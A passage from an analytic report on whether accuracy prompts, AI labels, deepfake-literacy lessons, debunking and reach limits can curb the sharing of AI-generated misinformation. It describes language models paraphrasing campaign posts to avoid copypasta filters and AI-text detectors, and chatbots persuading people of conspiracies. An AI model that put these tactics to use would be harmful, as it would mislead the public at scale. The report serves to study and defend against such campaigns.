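Whether volume cancels a prompt's effect depends on how fast the number of false posts is growing, and the best available evidence of that growth is a fact-checker's workload. Full Fact, a British charity, suspected AI in 4 of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, though its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) presents this as an anecdotal impression, not a rigorous count. By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly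 a quarter of everything Full Fact checked, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

If a quarter of all false posts were AI-generated, and none of them replaced posts people would have made anyway, there would be a third more false posts than without AI. That is more than the 27% increase that cancels a 3% prompt even at R = 0.9. The proportion in the study of misleading posts on X was much lower, at 7.3%. On the same assumption, AI would add about 8% more false posts, enough to cancel the prompt at R = 0.5 but not at R = 0.8.

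Both calculations probably overstate the growth, because AI-generated falsehoods partly replace other kinds. Someone who would once have put a false caption on an old photograph of a flood can now generate an image instead, without adding to the number of false posts. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine, and striking AI videos are an obvious choice, so AI's share of their checks could rise faster than its share of false posts.

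Fabrication isn't yet the main problem, either. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a warning in Full Fact's annual report that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. Generative AI can help with misleading uses too, for example by writing the caption, but the genuine clip or statistic already exists, so easier fabrication makes less difference there.

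Full Fact and the University of Westminster have also studied how much harm AI-generated falsehoods could do. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* analyses 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people across the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They include videos, faked audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. The researchers judged that 94 of the items (83.9%) gave a substantively false or misleading impression and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Using a model of harm developed at the university, they found that 46 items (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as social unrest, financial loss from a scam or damage to health. The other 66 (58.9%) had little or no such potential.

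The study measures potential rather than observed harm, and Full Fact presents the items as a snapshot, so the 41.1% may not hold for AI-generated falsehoods in general. But it suggests that counting posts is a poor way to estimate damage. Total harm grows with volume if harmful and harmless fakes increase at the same rate, but if most of the growth is in harmless fakes, a platform could have 27% more false posts with hardly any more harm.

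The fear that AI would fill feeds with low-effort material looks better founded. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), an article in the trade publication Social Media Today, lists the countermeasures that platforms have taken. For example, Snapchat will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, Reddit has stepped up enforcement against AI-generated spam, and Pinterest lets users limit how much AI-generated content they see. Most of this material is not misinformation, so the measures are better evidence of how much AI-generated content there is than of how much of it is false. The calculation needs a count of all the false posts on a large platform before and after generative AI became common, but nobody seems to have published one.

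Bulk production can matter even if no single post goes viral. The 20 most widely seen posts on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 together made up about 0.03% of Feed views in the United States. Almost all the posts people see reach few others, and fact-checkers will never look at most of them.

### The same claim in many wordings

Bulk production can be used to repeat a claim, and people tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Political campaigns have long exploited this effect by having many accounts post identical text, known as copypasta, but readers can recognise such posts as a campaign and platforms can filter them. Rewording each post with a language model avoids both problems.

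*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared copied posts with AI paraphrases. The researchers took copied posts from two real American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and one spreading a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them. The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary and kept most of the original meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 Americans copied, paraphrased or control posts. In the copied and paraphrased groups, 7 of every 10 posts carried the campaign's message.

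Repeating a claim in paraphrased posts raised belief in that exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, which was not significant (p = 0.091), and repeating it in copied posts had no measurable effect. Paraphrased posts made people think the broader false story had wider public support (p = 0.022). The effect of copied posts on perceived support was not significant (p = 0.112), but neither was the difference between the two methods (p = 0.487).

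The sharing results are the most relevant to prompts. People who had seen copied posts were less likely than the control group to say they would share one, by a highly significant 0.19 points on the study's scale. Paraphrased posts lowered sharing intentions by only 0.06 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the two groups were compared directly, people were 0.08 points more willing to share paraphrased posts than copied ones, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.075).

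Paraphrasing did not make people more willing to share. At most, it prevented the drop in willingness that identical posts seem to cause, perhaps because readers get tired of them or recognise a campaign. A prompt would therefore have to work on people about as willing to share as usual, but across more posts. Dash and colleagues note that they asked about only one post per person, whereas real users decide about each post they see. If copied posts lose appeal with every repetition and paraphrased ones don't, the gap in total sharing could become much larger than 0.08 points suggests, but the experiment can't show whether that happens.

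The experiment may have missed some effects on belief. Participants mostly rejected the claims from the start, rating the exact claims about 2.5 out of 6 on average, and repetition works best on claims that people are unsure about. They also saw the posts in a single session, while a real campaign can spread them over weeks. On the other hand, the experiment may have overstated the effects of repetition, because few real feeds devote seven posts in ten to one message.

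Dash and colleagues found that paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (p = 0.046). Republicans in the control group already rated the claims 3.93 on average, above the middle of the scale, compared with 2.01 for Democrats. Because prompts cut sharing most for headlines that look false, this result suggests that they could have less effect when repetition makes a claim look truer to people already inclined to believe it. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the p-value is only just below 0.05.

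Paraphrasing also gets around some kinds of friction. A platform that slows a post after it has been forwarded several times, as WhatsApp's forwarding caps do, has to recognise it as the same post. If each account posts its own version, the count starts at zero for each one. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't help much either. Dash and colleagues tested five detectors on the election posts, and each detector's average accuracy across copied and paraphrased posts was between 51% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

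### Messages written for one reader

Generative AI can also tailor a falsehood to each reader, for example by using their age, politics or worries. This could defeat an accuracy prompt.

A tailored message may look truer to the reader it was written for. In the prediction formula for AI-generated falsehoods, this raises *x*, the post's perceived accuracy, for that reader, even if everyone else would find the post as doubtful as before. A platform that measured *x* by showing the post to a random sample of users would get it wrong, because most of the sample would be people the post was not written for.

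Tailoring may also make a post more appealing without making it more believable. In the earlier example of the attentional spotlight, a plainly false post that suited the user's party scored −3 + 2 = −1 once the user thought about accuracy, so they scrolled past. If tailoring doubles the post's political appeal, the score becomes −3 + 4 = +1, and the user shares the post even after thinking about accuracy and knowing that it is false.

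The size of tailoring's effect is disputed. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites work showing that personalisation makes AI-written messages more persuasive, and an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponents. In debates where one side was more persuasive, that side was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. This figure compares a tailored AI with a human, so it combines the effect of tailoring with GPT-4's general skill at arguing.

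In a much larger set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with chatbots. Personalisation added less than one percentage point, on average, to the change in people's opinions. How developers had trained the model to persuade and what they told it to do mattered far more.

The smaller figure would barely reduce a prompt's effect. In the European survey about the war in Ukraine, the proportion of readers who took a post for real was 23 percentage points lower for fakes than for real news. If tailoring raised the proportion for fakes by one point, *x* would rise by about 0.04 and the prompt would lose about 5% of its usual effect. Tailoring would have to raise that proportion by about 10 points to halve the effect. This conversion is rough, because the chatbot experiments measured opinions on policy rather than belief in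 false posts, and neither included an accuracy prompt or a decision to share.

Chatbot conversations may be a greater threat than tailored posts, because a chatbot can answer each objection. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) states its finding in its title. Prompts and sharing friction cannot affect the conversation itself, since nobody shares anything during it. They could act only later, if the person posts about the conspiracy, and by then the person believes it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) suggests that the same ability can also improve accuracy, so a platform could in principle tailor its own corrections.

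A message written for one reader probably suits that reader's friends less well, so tailored falsehoods may be reshared less and depend on someone sending out many versions. Accuracy prompts do least against that kind of campaign.

### Automated accounts

Accuracy prompts don't reach automated accounts, such as a script that reposts every message containing a certain hashtag. These accounts therefore reduce the effect of a prompt in proportion to how much of the sharing they do. If they produce half of a false post's reshares, a 3% cut in resharing by people reduces resharing by 1.5% overall. At R = 0.9, total shares then fall by 12% instead of 21%, and a 13.5% increase in the number of false posts would cancel that reduction.

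The 3% estimate excludes some automated accounts. For example, the researchers who sent private messages on Twitter screened out likely bots beforehand, so their result describes people. A platform that applies such an estimate to all sharing of false posts, including automated sharing, will overestimate the effect.

Automated accounts can also raise a post's ranking by liking it and commenting on it, which leads the platform to recommend it to more people. Accuracy prompts and friction on the share button don't affect this.

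Friction works somewhat better than accuracy prompts against automated accounts, depending on the design. Software can click through a pop-up, but a daily cap on shares slows an automated account. Its operator can respond by running more accounts. With a cap of 20 shares a day, reaching 1,000 takes 50 accounts. The cap is useful only if creating accounts takes money or effort, for instance because the platform asks for a phone number.

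An account run by a language model can read an accuracy prompt if the prompt appears in the text of the feed, but the model may not act on it. An operator who wants to spread a falsehood will have told the model to do so, and nobody seems to have tested whether a one-line reminder would change the behaviour of a model with such instructions.

### Accuracy prompts on GPT models

One paper has tested accuracy prompts on language models without such instructions. In *The Intervention Effect of Accuracy Prompt on Misinformation Sharing*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran three studies on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Readers could easily mistake the results for evidence about people, but the studies had no human participants.

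In the first study, the models were asked how willing they would be to share news headlines from earlier research on people. After an accuracy prompt, both models became less willing to share false headlines and more willing to share true ones, and GPT-4o improved more. The second study replaced the headlines with TruthfulQA, a set of test questions built around common misconceptions, and discernment again improved. The third used news from after the models' training data ended, to rule out memorisation of which stories were false. GPT-4o still improved significantly, but GPT-3.5 improved little.

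Jiang and colleagues conclude that the prompt shifts the models' attention towards accuracy and sets off deeper analysis, much as the inattention account describes for people. The results fit a simpler explanation, which is that the models are trained to follow instructions and treat the reminder as an instruction to share only accurate news. People scrolling through a feed can ignore the reminder, and unlike models, they also share out of habit or to amuse friends.

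Peng and colleagues' "digital twins", models that each imitated a particular person, responded to accuracy prompts much more than people did. They were poor imitations in general, as a twin's answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the person it imitated across all 19 studies. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the five ways in which twins distort human behaviour.

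*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) found that language models simulating survey respondents systematically overstated the link between believing a false claim and being willing to share it, and largely ignored information about whom each person talked to. The study gave the models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys, two American and one South Korean, and asked the models to rate false claims as those people would. Among the real respondents, the correlation between belief and willingness to share was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics.

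The link between belief and sharing is central to accuracy prompts, which are supposed to work on people who would share things they don't believe. If simulated users share mostly what they believe, a prompt has little to correct and could look weaker than it is. If the model responds too strongly to reminders, prompts look stronger than they are. Because these errors go in opposite directions, researchers can't correct a simulated estimate with a standard discount.

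The GPT results are more useful for a platform that uses language models to moderate or rank posts. Adding an accuracy reminder to the model's instructions costs almost nothing and might improve its decisions, although the model would normally already have more specific instructions about accuracy.

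## Combining prompts with AI labels, skills training and reach limits

An accuracy prompt fails when the reader can't tell that a post is false, doesn't care whether it is, or isn't the one spreading it. Other measures address each of these cases, and platforms have adopted several. Researchers have mostly tested these measures separately, so the argument for combining them with prompts is partly inference.

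### AI labels for readers who can't tell

An AI label marks a post as made or altered with AI. It gives readers information that an accuracy prompt relies on them already having.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* compared label wordings in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans, in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The post had either no label or one of several. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

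| Label | Change in belief | Change in sharing intention |
|---|---|---|
| October: "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| October: "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False" (average) | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| December: AI-generated | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| December: edited or digitally altered | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| December: any label adding that the image "could mislead people" (average) | −0.28 | −0.13 |

(The figures are in standard deviations. Some are worked back from the published totals on the assumption that the groups were of equal size.)

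All the labels made people believe the claim less, but a label that mentioned only AI hardly changed their willingness to share it. Averaged across the two experiments, the AI-only label reduced sharing by about 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a 0.14 decrease to a 0.02 increase. Accuracy prompts usually have an effect of roughly 0.1 standard deviations in surveys, so an AI label could be nearly as effective as a prompt or have no effect. Labels that suggest harm or falsehood seem to work better, although many of the December effects on sharing were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

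One explanation, based on the inattention account, is that the label tells readers something relevant to whether the post is true but doesn't make them consider truth when they decide what to share. A prompt might get them to do so. Chan and colleagues' finding that accuracy prompts reduced sharing only when the post also carried a "False" label fits this idea, but nobody seems to have tested a prompt together with an AI label.

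The prediction formula for AI-generated falsehoods gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose that typical true and false posts are half a standard deviation apart in perceived accuracy, and that a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.2 standard deviations. The fake's *x* then falls by 0.4. If it started at 0.85, where a prompt has no effect, it would drop to 0.45, and a prompt would regain about half its usual effect.

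That calculation assumes people notice the label, but some participants said they missed it even with just one post to look at. Every image in the experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether the labels would also have made people doubt true posts.

The evidence is less favourable for text. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a 2026 experiment, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which 433 people rated eight short posts about topics such as food safety and heart health. GPT-4 wrote all of them, some accurate and some imitating common rumours. A notice that the text "was detected as being generated by AI" made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible.

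The researchers suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a factual-sounding rumour more believable when it has an AI label. That could also explain the difference from the image experiments. Readers learn from an AI label on a photograph that the supposed evidence is fabricated, but from one on a paragraph they learn only who wrote it. However, Altay and Gilardi's participants doubted headlines with AI labels whether they were true or false, so the boost for false text may depend on the topic or the wording. The boost may also come from the particular rumours the researchers chose, since they used only eight posts.

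Adding detail to the label doesn't seem to help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, AI-generated images with a short, medium or long label. The longest label named the AI model and warned that the image might not show real events. Participants found it clearer and more informative, but they were no less willing to share the images and no less likely to believe them. Every AI image had a label, so the experiment doesn't show how labeling compares with no label.

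Users rarely tap AI labels to read the details behind them. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Facebook displayed its "AI info" label more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times, or roughly once per 15,000 displays. Instagram's rate was similar.

### An AI label is not a verdict on truth

An AI label describes how someone made a post, not whether its claim is true. Meta found that the two are only loosely connected after it introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

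Missing labels can also do harm, because readers who are used to seeing labels on AI content may take an unlabelled post for a genuine one. Researchers call this implied authenticity. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 realistic videos are AI-generated and a platform labels 60 of them. Only 40 of the remaining 940 are AI-generated, or about 4%, compared with 10% before labelling, so readers are right to trust unlabelled videos more. But they also trust the 40 fakes more, and those probably include the most harmful ones, because people who want to deceive others have the strongest reason to avoid a label.

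The paper on the image experiments raises this as a risk and cites Altay and Gilardi's study as evidence against it. The experiments didn't test it, since each participant saw a single post.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited hundreds of synthetic images and videos in October 2025 and found that platforms frequently failed to label them. A second audit in March 2026 also found gaps, partly because labels often depend on data attached to the file. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) acknowledges that such labels can disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere or uploads it again. To address this, TikTok uses an invisible watermark that only its own systems can read. The watermark helps with videos made with TikTok's tools or uploaded with the data intact, but not with files that arrive with neither the watermark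 nor the data.

### Lessons in spotting deepfakes

Platforms can also teach people to recognise fakes that carry no label. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* argues for such training, noting that accuracy prompts depend on a skill people often lack when judging deepfake images.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons:

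- a written list of common errors in AI-generated images
- the same list with example pictures
- a game of finding the errors
- practice at telling real images from fakes, with feedback
- an explanation of how image generators work

Participants then judged whether each of 15 images was real or fake and said whether they would share it. Two weeks later they did the same with a different set. The lessons improved people's ability to recognise deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real images, whereas earlier tips about deepfakes had made people doubt real images too.

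In the test by Xue and colleagues, viewers mistook 38.5% of AI videos for real footage, which put the highest plausible *x* at 0.61 and the predicted cut in sharing from a prompt at 3%. If a lesson lowered that share by 13 points, to 25.5%, and left judgments of real footage unchanged, *x* would fall to 0.40 and the predicted cut would rise to 5%. The lessons covered still images, so a gain of this size for video is an assumption.

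The lessons' effect on sharing did not last, and three of the formats teach people to look for errors such as inconsistent lighting, which become rarer as generators improve. A platform would have to keep rewriting and repeating the lessons.

A platform that offers lessons also has to get people to take them. *TikTok launches AI literacy measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a guide to identifying AI-generated content that TikTok published in July 2026, and a planned hub that teaches practical skills to users who search for AI-related terms. TikTok had already announced a $2 million fund for experts who make videos about AI literacy. The hub will mostly reach people who are already curious about AI, whereas the researchers gave the lessons to everyone in the trained groups. Videos in the main feed are closer to the experiment, because users see them without searching.

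### Disclaimers and debunking

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested a warning about AI's errors. The warning lowered readers' trust in AI but did not by itself stop a misleading article from influencing them, so readers can come to distrust a source and still be influenced by what it told them. The article was about as influential when the researchers attributed it to a human as when they attributed it to AI. A disclaimer like those on real platforms, which said that AI-generated information may be misleading, did not change the article's influence either.

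Debunking the specific claim after people had read it reduced the article's influence even without the warning. An accuracy prompt has the same weakness as the disclaimer because neither contains information about the claim.

Debunking takes time because someone must check each claim, and the false post keeps spreading meanwhile. When falsehoods are produced in bulk, though, debunking has an advantage over counting how often users forward a message, because one check covers every paraphrase of a claim if the platform can match them. The experiments measured reasoning, so it is still unclear how corrections affect the sharing of AI-generated falsehoods.

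### Prompts on posts already identified as false

Once a platform has identified a post as false, it can put a content-specific prompt on that post alone to tell readers it is false. With an accuracy prompt, the platform only asks readers a question.

Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues (2026), in *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, tested notices on false posts in a randomised trial with 294 Americans who had had cancer or cared for someone with it. Over five sessions in spring 2025, participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed of 80 posts, two of which made false claims about cancer treatment. In one group, each false post carried the notice "This post has been flagged as false and potentially harmful" and invited participants to report it. Another group also saw that 47 or 48 people had already flagged the post, and learned that the platform would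 remove a post for checking once 50 people had flagged it. The control group saw the same posts without notices.

| | No prompt | Standard prompt | Prompt with number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts that participants flagged | 12% | 26% | 38% |
| False posts that participants liked | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Willingness to share, from 1 to 5 | 2.33 | 1.57 | 1.75 |

Willingness to share, measured from the bottom of the scale, fell by 57% with the standard prompt and 44% with the number of flags. Accuracy prompts cut it by about 10% in surveys. The comparison is rough, because participants in the cancer trial had to look at each post before answering, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A verdict also works on convincing fakes, since readers don't have to notice anything wrong themselves.

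The notice's weakness is that its verdict has to be right. No true post in the trial carried the notice, so Lazard and colleagues could not measure how many accurate posts a mistaken notice would suppress. It would probably suppress many, given how readily people acted on it.

Errors can also become hard to undo. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that attaches an automatic judgment of whether a story is true and shows each reader how earlier readers reacted. The model weighs each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its odds of being right. If a reader's own impression is right 60% of the time, its weight is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. An automatic judgment that is right 80% of the time has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, as much as 3.4 readers' impressions.

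A reader who thinks a story is false but sees the platform call it true therefore goes along with the platform, because 1.39 outweighs 0.41. That reader's reaction adds no new information, so every later reader is in the same position. For the one story in five that the platform gets wrong, every reader agrees with the mistake. Real readers defer to the platform less. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, the average person trusted the automatic judgment less than their own impression but as much as the judgments of three to six other readers. A minority followed it immediately.

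Flag counts have the same problem. In the cancer trial, notices doubled or tripled the number of flags, so 50 flags on a post with a notice are much weaker evidence than 50 unprompted flags. A platform that removes posts after a set number of flags should count only flags made before the notice appeared.

### Readers who don't care

Some people share posts they know are fake. A plain AI label suits harmless jokes because it barely reduces sharing but makes the next viewer less likely to take the joke for news. This works only if the label stays attached when someone copies the post to another app.

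For damaging falsehoods, a platform needs to reduce the sharing itself. Labels that mention harm reduced sharing more than labels that mention only AI, but no experiment has separated participants who didn't care about accuracy from those who hadn't thought about it. The cancer trial can't separate them either, because its participants had unusually strong personal reasons to care whether a treatment works. Friction such as a forwarding cap is the safer choice for people who don't care about accuracy, because it doesn't depend on their motives.

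### What platforms do about recommendations

A platform can stop recommending a post that its own system is spreading. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that it would do this to realistic AI-generated content whose creators haven't labelled it. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that it notifies creators when a post's reach is limited, and that they can restore it by disclosing the use of AI or requesting a review. Creators who repeatedly leave out the label face restrictions on their whole profile or Page.

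EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately and extended the labelling requirement from realistic video and audio to photorealistic still images. Meta's help pages had previously exempted images, such as a picture of a person riding a bull. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, adds that obviously unreal animation and lightly edited images still need no label. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram had made a similar change on 31 August for accounts built around AI-generated people.

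The rule could reduce views far more than a prompt does for the posts it applies to. A typical Facebook post would lose over a third of its views if it lost its recommendations, compared with about 1% from a prompt that cuts sharing by 3%.

But the rule penalizes creators for concealing their use of AI, and only indirectly for spreading falsehoods. A fabricated video can still be recommended if its creator labels it, and the rule doesn't cover real footage with a false caption. Labeled fakes will presumably be believed a little less, as in the image experiments, but reach about as many people as before. Instagram also acknowledges that "our systems may not always get this right" in its announcement, quoted in Hutchinson (2026), *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given its record of leaving harmful AI videos online.

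YouTube made the opposite choice. Its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that since May 2026 the company has automatically labelled videos in which it detects significant photorealistic AI use, and has moved the label to a more prominent place. A label alone doesn't change whether YouTube recommends a video. In late 2025, TikTok began testing a setting that lets users choose how much AI-generated content appears in their feeds. It also removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026. Of these measures, only removing accounts targets automated sharing, which labels and lessons don't affect.

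X is testing automatic labels that also explain how a post used AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, suggests that users may be less likely to reshare a labelled post. The image experiments provide little support for this unless the label also conveys that the post is misleading.

No large platform seems to use accuracy prompts or sharing friction specifically against AI-generated content. The closest example is a warning that X introduced in January 2026. According to The Tech Outlook's *X introduces “Manipulated media” alert to curb misleading posts* (2026), users who engage with a post containing fake or deceptively edited visuals see the words "Stay informed: Manipulated media". The warning covers ordinary editing as well as AI, and it labels the media as manipulated instead of asking users a question. TikTok's "share anyway?" reminder applied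 to videos that fact-checkers couldn't verify, whether or not they were made with AI.

With little extra work, platforms that already detect AI-generated content could show an accuracy prompt beside the share button on realistic AI-generated posts. This would focus the prompt on the posts most likely to need it, without requiring platforms to decide whether each one is false. Users would learn from the label that a post is AI-generated, and the prompt would give them a reason to consider that before sharing.

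### Matching measures to failures

| Why a prompt fails | Measure | What it needs in order to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader can't tell | AI label that also warns the post could mislead | Reliable detection of AI, and a judgment that the post is misleading | Unlabelled fakes may look more genuine |
| The reader can't tell | Short lessons in spotting fakes | Fakes with visible errors, and users who take the lessons | Users' time, and constant updating |
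| The reader can't tell | Debunking | Someone to check the claim, and readers who see the correction | Slow, while the post keeps spreading |
| The reader can't tell, or may not care | Prompt on a post already identified as false | A correct verdict | Mistaken verdicts suppress true posts |
| The reader doesn't care, and the post is a harmless joke | Plain AI label | A label that survives copying | Sharing barely falls |
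| The reader doesn't care, and the post is harmful | Friction, such as a forwarding cap | A way to count how far a post has travelled | True posts slow down too |
| The platform recommends the post | Limits on reach | Reliable detection of AI or of falsehood | Honest creators sometimes lose their audience |
| Automated accounts share the post | Removal of fake accounts | Detection that keeps up with new accounts | Some genuine users lose their accounts |
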